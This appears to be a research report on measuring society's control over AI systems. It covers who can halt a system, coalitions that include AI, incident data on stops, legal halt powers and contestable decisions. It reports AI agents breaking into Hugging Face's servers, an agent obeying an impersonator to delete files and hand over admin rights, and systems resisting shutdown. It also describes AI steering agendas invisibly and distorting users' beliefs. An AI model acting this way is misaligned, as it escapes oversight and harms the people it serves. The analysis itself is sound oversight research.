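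| Regulators who must agree to a halt | Minimal coalitions for halting | Share of coalitions that can halt the system | Share that can keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5 | 31/32 | 1/32 |
| Any two | 10 | 26/32 | 6/32 |
| Any three | 10 | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| Any four | 5 | 6/32 | 26/32 |
| All five | 1 | 1/32 | 31/32 |

The number of minimal coalitions is a poor guide to control. With five regulators, there are five minimal coalitions whether any one regulator can halt the system or four must agree, although halting is far easier in the first case.

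The last two columns always add up to one, because a coalition can keep the system running exactly when the regulators outside it can't halt it. Making the system easier to halt therefore makes it harder to guarantee that it keeps running, which also matters to patients who depend on it.

Coleman also measured the power of individual members. A member's power to prevent action is the share of decisive coalitions that would fail if that member left. The power to initiate action is the share of unsuccessful coalitions that would become decisive if that member joined. When any one of the five regulators can halt the system, each has a power of 1/31 to prevent a halt and a power of 1 to initiate one. When all five must agree, these figures are reversed. A supplier that wants to avoid a halt would prefer the second rule, because it would need to persuade only one regulator.

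Coleman's index treats every coalition as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that each regulator has an independent 50% chance of supporting a halt. Real regulators may be much more reluctant. If each of five regulators has an independent 20% chance of supporting a halt, the chance of a halt is about 67% when any one of them can order it and 6% when three must agree. Coleman's index gives 97% and 50%.

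The index also doesn't measure breadth. If one of the five regulators makes every decision alone, that regulator belongs to half of the 32 possible coalitions, so the index is 16/32. Under majority rule among all five, the index is also 16/32.

### People and AI systems in the same group

Moon and Boudreaux apply the concept of decisive coalitions, the sets of actors that can decide for a group, to groups that include AI systems. Their model draws on *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences into decisions. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which sets of actors are decisive), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems).

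The model includes three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options people consider.

Suppose a committee of five doctors decides by majority vote whether to halt the dosing system. The hospital then changes the committee in one of these ways:

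| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Minimal coalitions with only people | Coleman's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five doctors | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Three doctors, after the hospital abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Three doctors and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two doctors and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Five doctors, with an AI system choosing their options | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1/2 |

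Coleman's index is the same for every committee, so it doesn't reflect these changes. The size of the minimal coalitions shows the loss of two seats, and their composition shows the presence of AI members. With two AI members, the doctors can still decide without AI support, but only if all three agree, and with three AI members they can't decide without it.

None of the figures shows whether AI controls the agenda by choosing which options people consider. Boudreaux told RAND that this influence would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. To detect it, someone would have to count the AI system that prepares the options as a participant and check what it leaves out.

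Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall within an AI system's authority. A falling override rate is ambiguous, since the recommendations may have improved. RAND researchers are also developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

### The end state and the problem of unanimity

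In the end state that Moon and Boudreaux define, there is only one minimal coalition, and it can decide every question. Boudreaux expects such a state to be hard to escape because the AI systems in control might never choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

Taken literally, however, the description also fits a committee of five doctors who must all agree before acting. The only minimal coalition is the whole committee, yet the doctors have lost no control to AI.

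Suppose any one doctor on a committee of five can halt the system. Keeping it running then requires all five to refrain from halting it, so only the whole committee can guarantee whichever of the two outcomes it wants. That makes the committee the only minimal coalition. An AI system that decides everything alone is also the only minimal coalition, but the two cases are very different. A warning based on the number of minimal coalitions therefore has to take into account who belongs to them and which decisions they can make.

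### Experts who follow the same AI

Several people may each have a vote without judging independently. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and made a policy recommendation. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for four decisions about the analysis and for the recommendation.

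On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half thought their final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

If a committee of five doctors consulted the same AI system and each had an independent 86% chance of following it, a majority would follow it about 98% of the time. The ten smallest groups that could carry a vote would still consist only of people, but a fault in the AI's reasoning could mislead most of the committee at once.

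The experiment may overstate how much people would defer to an AI system in an emergency. Both options were defensible, so participants had little reason to resist a good argument for either. They might be more sceptical if the system advised them to ignore a series of overdoses.

### Who has stopped AI systems in practice

The incident study by Perez also shows who stops harmful AI systems. He drew his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which listed 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his classification, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of those because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

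Perez recorded no stop in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still recorded no stop.

Several kinds of actor were responsible for the 241 stops:

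| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

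Technical cut-offs were the least common mechanism, so a society that relied on them alone would lack the means used in 209 of the 241 stops. No kind of actor accounted for even a third of the stops, which suggests that breadth is useful in practice. But the figures don't show how often a second actor would have stepped in if the first hadn't.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where no one did. In 340 of them, an actor had the means to stop it but didn't. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. He classified none as impossible to stop even in principle.

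COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, illustrates missing authority. People documented its inaccuracy and racial bias and challenged it in court, but no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. Overall, authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases and technology in 126, but the proportions varied greatly:

| Type of case | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
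|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that doesn't act autonomously | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| AI agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Giving more institutions the authority to halt AI would therefore do little about most physical harms or AI agents.

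There is little evidence about software agents. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, and of the 30 agents without adequate stopping technology, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. Many physical harms involved no moving machine. Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18 of the 51 physical harms in which stopping technology was missing, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

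Incidents involving agents were the most likely to end with the system being stopped, at 32%, compared with 23% for systems that assist human decisions and 18% for systems that don't act autonomously. This may be because institutions are warier of autonomous systems, or because those systems are more dangerous. Perez found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected.

### How reliable the incident figures are

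The two language models agreed on what stopped a system, if anything did, in 80% of the incidents that Perez kept. They agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. He checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five.

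The finding that most incidents ended without a stop does not depend on how the disputed cases are settled. The models classified 677 incidents identically, and about 83% of those had no stop. Settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall share without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

The finding that authority is usually what's missing is much more fragile. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, and both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. One could equally say that these cases lack technology to screen out such content reliably. If they were counted that way, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to about 41%.

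Selection bias makes it hard to generalize from the 80% of incidents in which nobody stopped the system. The database collects reported harms, so a faulty system that someone quietly halts may never appear in it. Suppose 1,000 AI systems develop dangerous faults and people stop 900 of them in time. If the database includes 18 of those 900 and 72 of the other 100, then 80% of its incidents (72 of 90) have no stop, although people failed to stop only 10% of the faulty systems.

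### Who has the legal power to halt AI

Perez found binding requirements to stop a system in seven AI governance instruments, but only three of them provide for stopping one that is already running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The others use measures such as suspending a service or ending a licence, which may leave the system running elsewhere. No American law specific to AI empowers an authority to halt a running system. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

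In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this power would work in an emergency, because no dedicated institution supports it.

The EU relies more on private organisations. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, and the people who oversee the system for the hospital must be able to interrupt it. Public authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall, but none can operate the stop button that the law requires. Vietnam places duties on developers and providers after a serious incident, and separately allows state agencies to require suspension.

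### Many actors, one cloud provider

Counting the actors who can halt a system may miss a weakness they share. Suppose five hospital groups can each halt the dosing system nationwide, and each group's control fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five controls fail together once in 100,000 times. If all five run through one cloud provider that is unavailable 1% of the time, they fail together at least once in 100 times, which is about a thousand times as often, even though the number of groups is the same.

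The provider might also refuse to cooperate. If a halt requires the provider and any one of the hospital groups, every minimal coalition includes the provider, which therefore has a veto. Coleman's index falls from 31/32 when any one group can act alone to 31/64 when the provider must also agree.

Concentration can make intervention easier. Under EU law, a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name, which makes the page harder to find even if no one acts against the site that published it. If the dosing system runs on one provider's servers, an order to that provider may be enough to halt it everywhere. But a society that relies on this can intervene at only one point, and loses that option if the provider refuses or fails.

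AI agents often have the opposite problem, because their parts belong to different firms. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could interrupt an agent:

- the model itself;
- its connections to tools and services;
- the server that runs the agent's program, which carries out the model's instructions;
- the servers that run the model;
- the processors beneath them;
- the power supply.

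Intervening at any one of these points may only partly interrupt the program. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out earlier instructions. If a hospital blocks one tool, the program may use another. Six firms with stop controls may therefore form a single minimal coalition, in which all six must act, rather than six independent safeguards.

Such a coalition may have nobody in charge. When the Conficker computer worm began to spread in 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. Membership was voluntary, and one participant recalled that the coalition couldn't force members to do anything because they would have left. Perez found no law that requires the firms behind an AI agent to cooperate in stopping it.

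### Authority without information

An actor with the right to halt a system may not know when to do so. The EU requires organisations that use high-risk AI to watch for danger, but they generally rely on the provider's instructions and can't inspect the model. Perez contrasts them with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but have their own engineers and flight data and can draw on independent accident investigations.

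Information can also reach people who lack authority. California requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York will have a similar requirement from January 2027. Neither law gives the recipient the power to interrupt the model.

Hugging Face had both information and technical control over its own systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026. It detected and stopped the intrusion before anyone had identified the source. This illustrates the value of an independent actor, since OpenAI's staff had not yet halted the tests. But Hugging Face could only defend its own servers and had no way to shut down the agents.

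A count of the actors able to intervene should include only those who would learn of a problem in time and have both the authority and the technical means to act. Suppose 12 bodies have authority over a dosing system, six of them have the technical means to stop it, and only two of those six receive incident reports within a day. The breadth is then two for a fault that becomes serious within a day.

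### The danger of wrongful halts

When more actors can halt a system, more of them can also misuse that power. In a case Perez cites, an AI agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges.

Suppose each of five regulators has a 60% chance of supporting a halt when a dosing system is faulty, and a 2% chance each year of supporting one when it is working properly. If their judgements are independent, the results are:

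| Regulators who must agree | Chance of halting a faulty system | Chance per year of halting a working one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 91% | 0.4% |
| Any three | 68% | 0.008% |
| All five | 8% | Almost zero |

Requiring two of the five regulators to agree, instead of letting one act alone, prevents about 96% of wrongful halts and lowers the chance of stopping a faulty system by only eight percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The calculation also assumes that the regulators make mistakes independently. If all five receive the same false report, requiring two to agree may provide little protection.

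Another approach lets actors halt a system quickly but makes their orders easy to challenge afterwards. Perez proposes that emergency orders include reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and be open to prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let a company seek reconsideration within 48 hours and require a decision within five days, but the company would have to obey the order in the meantime.

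Misuse can also carry a penalty. Passengers can use a railway's emergency alarm without asking permission, but using it without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine. The fine discourages pranks, though a heavy one could also deter someone who honestly suspects danger.

### Halting and redirecting

Many actors may be able to halt an AI system even when very few can redirect it. For example, any hospital can stop using a dosing system hosted by its supplier, but only the supplier can retrain the model.

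Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with a copy modify the model, but halting it everywhere then requires every holder to cooperate. With five holders, only one of the 32 possible coalitions can halt it, and with 20 holders, only one of more than a million can.

Redirecting also requires people to agree on what should happen instead. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that such collective decisions arise repeatedly as developers build and deploy AI. The paper models a deployed AI system as a rule for combining people's preferences and uses social choice theory to assess whether such rules are desirable.

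Suppose three doctors decide by majority vote how to change a faulty dosing system. They can cap every dose, have a nurse approve each one, or restore an older version of the software. All three doctors would rather halt the system than leave it as it is, so they can agree on a halt immediately. But they rank the changes differently:

| Doctor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
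| A | Cap doses | Nurse approval | Older version |
| B | Nurse approval | Older version | Cap doses |
| C | Older version | Cap doses | Nurse approval |

Two of the three doctors prefer capping doses to nurse approval, two prefer nurse approval to the older version, and two prefer the older version to capping doses. Each option therefore loses to one of the others. If the doctors vote on two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins.

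Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome. Even though any two doctors could outvote the third, an AI assistant that prepared the agenda could decide how to redirect the system without a vote of its own.

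## What share of decisions can still be challenged and changed

Most people will never sit on a committee that can halt or redirect an AI system, so their control over it depends largely on whether they can contest its decisions about them and get wrong ones changed in time.

### Six steps to a changed decision

A patient who thinks an AI system has wrongly refused her treatment needs six things:

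- notice that someone made a decision and that AI played a part in it;
- a right to challenge it;
- usable evidence, such as the reasons for the decision and the data behind them;
- a reviewer who is independent of whoever made the decision;
- a result in time, while the treatment can still help;
- a remedy, which means that the reviewer can change the decision and the hospital complies.

A decision can't be contested in practice if any one step is missing. Suppose 80% of an insurer's decisions carry a right of appeal, the insurer tells half of the people who have that right, and half of those it tells can appeal before the decision takes effect. At most 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the decisions are contestable in practice. If 80% of the people who can appeal in time get usable evidence, 75% of those get an independent reviewer, and the reviewer can order a remedy in 90% of those cases, the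 share falls to about 11%.

By the same calculation, telling everyone who already has a right of appeal that they have it would raise the 20% to 40%, while giving everyone the right would raise it to only 25%.

Multiplying the shares like this works only if each is a share of the decisions that passed the previous step. If 80% of all decisions carry a right of appeal and the insurer sends notices about 50% of all decisions, anywhere from 30% to 50% of decisions could have both a right of appeal and a notice.

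The number of appeals can't measure contestability by itself, because people who are satisfied with a decision have no reason to appeal it. An auditor could instead draw 200 decisions at random and check whether every step of a challenge would have worked for each one. If 40 decisions pass, the estimated share of contestable decisions is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

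### Rights in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

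The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22. The article may not apply if a nurse approves every dose that the AI system proposes, even at a rate of hundreds an hour. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Even when Article 22 applies, the person who intervenes may work for the organisation that made the decision. The organisation also normally has a month to respond to a request, which may be soon enough for a loan but not for a dose.

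Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including some used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can use it as evidence in a challenge, but Article 86 does not provide a reviewer or a remedy. The right also applies only to systems on one of the Act's lists. A dosing system would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, but medical devices are not on that list, so Article 86 would not entitle patients to an explanation.

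Neither law requires organisations to publish how many people use these rights or how often they succeed, so the share of decisions that can be contested has to be estimated from other evidence.

### What counts as one decision

The dosing system might adjust 1,000 patients' doses every hour, making 24,000 adjustments a day. Someone could count each adjustment as a decision, or each of the 1,000 treatment plans, or only the single decision to use the system. If patients can challenge their plans but not the hourly adjustments, the contestable share is 100% when counting plans and zero when counting adjustments.

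AI agents raise the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running, sometimes long after the person who gave it has moved on. People may be unable to challenge each of the agent's actions in time, but they could challenge the instruction. To make this possible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they treat the figure as rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

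Counting every decision equally can hide whether people can challenge the important ones. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 9,900 decisions about appointment times, all contestable, and 100 about who gets surgery, none of them contestable. The contestable share is 99%, but it falls to 9% if each surgery decision counts 1,000 times as much as an appointment decision. Choosing that weight requires judging how much surgery matters, and patients may judge differently from managers. Publishing a separate share for each kind of decision lets readers apply their own weights.

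Some automated choices are too numerous and too small to appeal individually. A social media feed may rank thousands of posts a day for one person, who would gain little from challenging any one ranking. People need a way to challenge the rule that produces the rankings. The EU requires the largest platforms to let users turn off personalised content, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. That one setting can change thousands of choices, but it doesn't let users correct the personalisation.

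Choices about which options reach people are harder still to include. Suppose an AI system shows a job advertisement to 10,000 of the 50,000 people qualified for the job, and the employer later rejects 100 applicants, all of whom can appeal. Every recorded decision is contestable. If we also count the decisions not to show the advertisement to the other 40,000 people, the contestable share falls to about 0.25%. Those people can't appeal because they don't know they were excluded. Similarly, officials can't object if they don't know that an AI system has left an option off their agenda. An auditor could detect the exclusion by creating matched profiles and comparing which advertisements each one receives.

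### Denials by American health insurers

Some of the best data on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

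Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers reversed about 9% of their denials, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share of these that were wrong may be lower than the 80.7% reversal rate on appeal, because people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because they supply a missing document. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged denials would have been overturned on appeal, that would be about 900,000, more than twice the number insurers reversed.

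People can therefore have little control even when appeals often succeed, because few people appeal and the rest never benefit. An insurer may also have little reason to improve. If it wrongly denies 100 requests worth $1,000 each and 12 patients appeal and win, it still saves $88,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. Even the 12 who win may have waited for treatment they needed.

A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the original decisions were sound or that the reviewers rarely disagree with their employer. Reviewers' independence seems to matter. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that, among the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in a large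 part of the individual insurance market. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which an independent body automatically reviews every denial that the insurer upholds. A US government inspector has suggested that this leads insurers to check their own denials more carefully.

KFF used different data and methods for the two years, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage isn't evidence of a trend. The newer rules let insurers publish percentages without the underlying counts, so an insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

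Denial rates also depend heavily on how many requests an insurer receives. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. An insurer can lower its denial rate, without any patient getting more care, by requiring approval for treatments that it almost always approves.

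Insurers use AI to help review requests, but these figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. They show how well people can contest decisions in a large system with formal rights of appeal, but not whether AI has made this harder.

### Removals by social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove posts or suspend accounts, and to let users appeal. Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

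Turning such figures into a share of all decisions requires knowing how many decisions there were. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared two official counts for the second half of 2025, one from a public database to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each decision, and the other from the platforms' own reports. Excluding advertisements, the database contained 0.17 million actions for breaches of YouTube's terms that the company found on its own initiative, while YouTube's report contained 29.95 million.

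Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tallies the complaints that platforms reported for the same six months. YouTube reported about 7 million, which is 41 for every action in the database, or about one for every four actions in YouTube's own report. Some of the complaints may concern advertisements or other decisions outside both counts, but the first ratio is still useless as an appeal rate.

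TikTok's two counts are closer together, at 169 million and 259 million, and its software makes most of the decisions without human involvement. Its figures allow a rough comparison with the insurers:

| | Decisions | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded | Share of all decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million denials | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
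| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 169 or 259 million actions | 9% or 6% | 46.2% | 4% or 3% |

A user who wants to appeal also needs to know how, and what to argue against. Platforms must include information about appeals in the statement they send to the user, but the public database has no field for it (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026), so outsiders can't use the database to check whether users received it. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most entries cite only a violation of the platform's terms. If users receive equally vague reasons, they have to guess which rule they broke.

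Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but few do. Maynard counted about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. The independent bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided, which makes them look very effective.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, ruled for the user in 88% of about 10,300 cases between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Most of these rulings were made by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When the Centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its rulings are not binding, they took 65 days on average, and platforms don't consistently say whether they have complied. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, the Centre had reviewed the content in fewer than 150.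 The other users formally had notice, a right to challenge the decision and an independent reviewer, but they lacked the evidence and often got no remedy.

### Decisions people make with an AI assistant

Many decisions that AI influences have no formal procedure for appeal, because the person affected is also the person deciding. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for three risks: that the assistant would distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that depend on their values.

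One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each risk. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, and the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. Researchers read summaries of groups of conversations to protect users' privacy.

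Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three risks at that level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software development. There were also signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted distorted beliefs and, for example, acted on them. In 0.018%, they had taken actions that conflicted with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it.

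These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. They think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people may never realise what happened or may not return to tell the assistant. In separate data from users who rated their conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons. Users also rated conversations with these risks higher than average.

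The study is relevant to the first step, noticing a mistake. It doesn't measure contestability itself. Anyone in these conversations could have disagreed with Claude, asked a friend or closed the window. But if an assistant has convinced a user that his colleagues are spying on him, he sees no mistake to challenge, and his high rating would count as satisfaction. A survey of whether users felt able to reject the assistant's advice would not detect this problem.

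### Who leads the work at an AI company

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This shows a rapid change in who does the work, but not how much of it people can still challenge. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the work and staff can effectively challenge 95% of the work that people lead. If staff can also challenge 90% of the work that Claude leads, the overall share is about 94%. If they can challenge only 40% of it, the overall share is about 81%. To determine which case is closer to the truth, Anthropic would have to publish how often staff examined Claude's decisions, how often they disagreed, and whether they did so before the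 next step depended on the result.

Even a share of 100% would describe only what Anthropic's staff can challenge, not what patients or the public can.

### Counting the decisions that change

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask AI developers to publish how many important decisions they recorded, how many someone challenged, and how many changed as a result. They consider the last number the most informative about control, more informative than the number of times someone stopped a system. A company whose staff regularly change its plans may never need an emergency stop. The challenge has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome. If the company records an objection only after the decision, it looks as if someone listened, but the objection could not have changed anything.

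The number of decisions changed after a challenge is hard to interpret without knowing how many needed changing. Suppose two developers each make 1,000 decisions. At the first, 200 are mistaken and challenges correct 20 of them. At the second, ten are mistaken and challenges correct nine. The first developer changes more than twice as many decisions but corrects only 10% of its mistakes, while the second corrects 90%. A manager could also inflate the count by proposing something absurd and withdrawing it when a colleague objects.

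An outside reviewer could reduce both problems by examining a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. The reviewer would estimate how many were mistaken given the information available at the time, and what share of those mistakes were corrected because of a challenge.

### Winning appeals without changing the system

People can win individual appeals for years without changing the policy they are appealing against. This happened in Australia with robodebt, an automated scheme, much simpler than modern AI, that began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The government took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed, and the government would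 demand money back.

Officials had reason to know that this was unlawful. In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A minister later told parliament that, from 2016, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had repeatedly questioned the legal basis for the debts (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

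The people who brought these cases had notice, a right of appeal and an independent reviewer, and some of them won. But an official inquiry found that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and carried on (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so other people with similar debts couldn't learn from them. The official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key ruling from 2017 (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

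The scheme continued until the Federal Court found it unlawful in November 2019. The Australian Government later accepted that institutional checks should have stopped it much earlier. In June 2026, a court approved the country's largest class action settlement, which brought the total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). About 125,000 people are due compensation (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

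An appeal gives people some control over a system only if someone uses the result to correct similar cases. Suppose the dosing system gives too much of a drug to 1,000 patients with kidney disease, and 100 of them appeal and win. If the hospital changes only their doses, the other 900 remain in danger. To protect them and later patients, it would have to search its records for the same error and have the supplier correct the model. A useful measure would therefore include the share of successful challenges that led the organisation to look for similar cases. That share appears to have been close to zero for robodebt's tribunal cases.

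A platform can correct every similar case without anyone challenging the rule behind them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions under the Digital Services Act enforced the platforms' own terms. Appeals Centre Europe decides whether a platform applied its policies correctly, with reference to human rights, but it doesn't write the policies. If a platform bans a subject outright, reviewers may uphold more of its removals, which lowers the reversal rate. That could look like greater accuracy, even though users can say less than before.

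A society can also change direction without anyone making a decision that a person could appeal. Suppose every patient may ask for a nurse, instead of the AI system, to set their dose, and 5% do. The hospital honours every request, so each patient's dose is contestable. But because so few patients ask, the hospital stops replacing nurses who retire, and after ten years it can no longer offer the choice. Patients could have prevented this only by acting together, such as by persuading the health ministry to require a minimum number of trained nurses.

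## Whether the measures can be combined into one number

A society may be able to halt AI systems quickly but find deployments expensive to undo, or it may have many bodies that can intervene but few decisions that anyone can contest. Judging whether it has more control overall than another society, or than it had last year, requires combining the measures.

### Comparisons that need no weights

If one society does at least as well as another on every measure, and better on at least one, it has more control, whichever measure matters most. This relation is called *dominance*. Of the two societies with the AI dosing system, the first can halt it faster and at lower cost, so it dominates the second on those two measures.

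*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) proves that dominance gives the same answer when the measures are rescaled, as long as each measure keeps its order. Dominance therefore works even for measures that only rank cases, such as the six-stage scale for buried waste.

The drawback is that dominance leaves many cases unranked. Foster and colleagues counted the pairs of countries it could rank in some well-known indices:

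| Index | Components | Pairs that dominance ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008, in its broadest grouping | 2 | 47.4% |
| The same index, divided more finely | 6 | 4.2% |
| The same index, divided more finely still | 10 | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% |

The Human Development Index works well because countries with high incomes also tend to have long life expectancies and good schools. Its top ten countries are much more alike, and one country scores at least as high as the other on every measure in only four of the 45 pairs.

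If the measures were unrelated and had no ties, dominance would rank one pair in eight with four measures and one in 16 with five. The share could be even lower for measures of control, because some of them conflict. Publishing a model's weights, for example, lets more people modify the model but makes it harder to halt every copy.

### Three rules, three winners

Suppose three societies are each scored from 0 to 1 on four measures, where 1 is best. We could combine each society's scores by taking their average, their minimum, or their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product.

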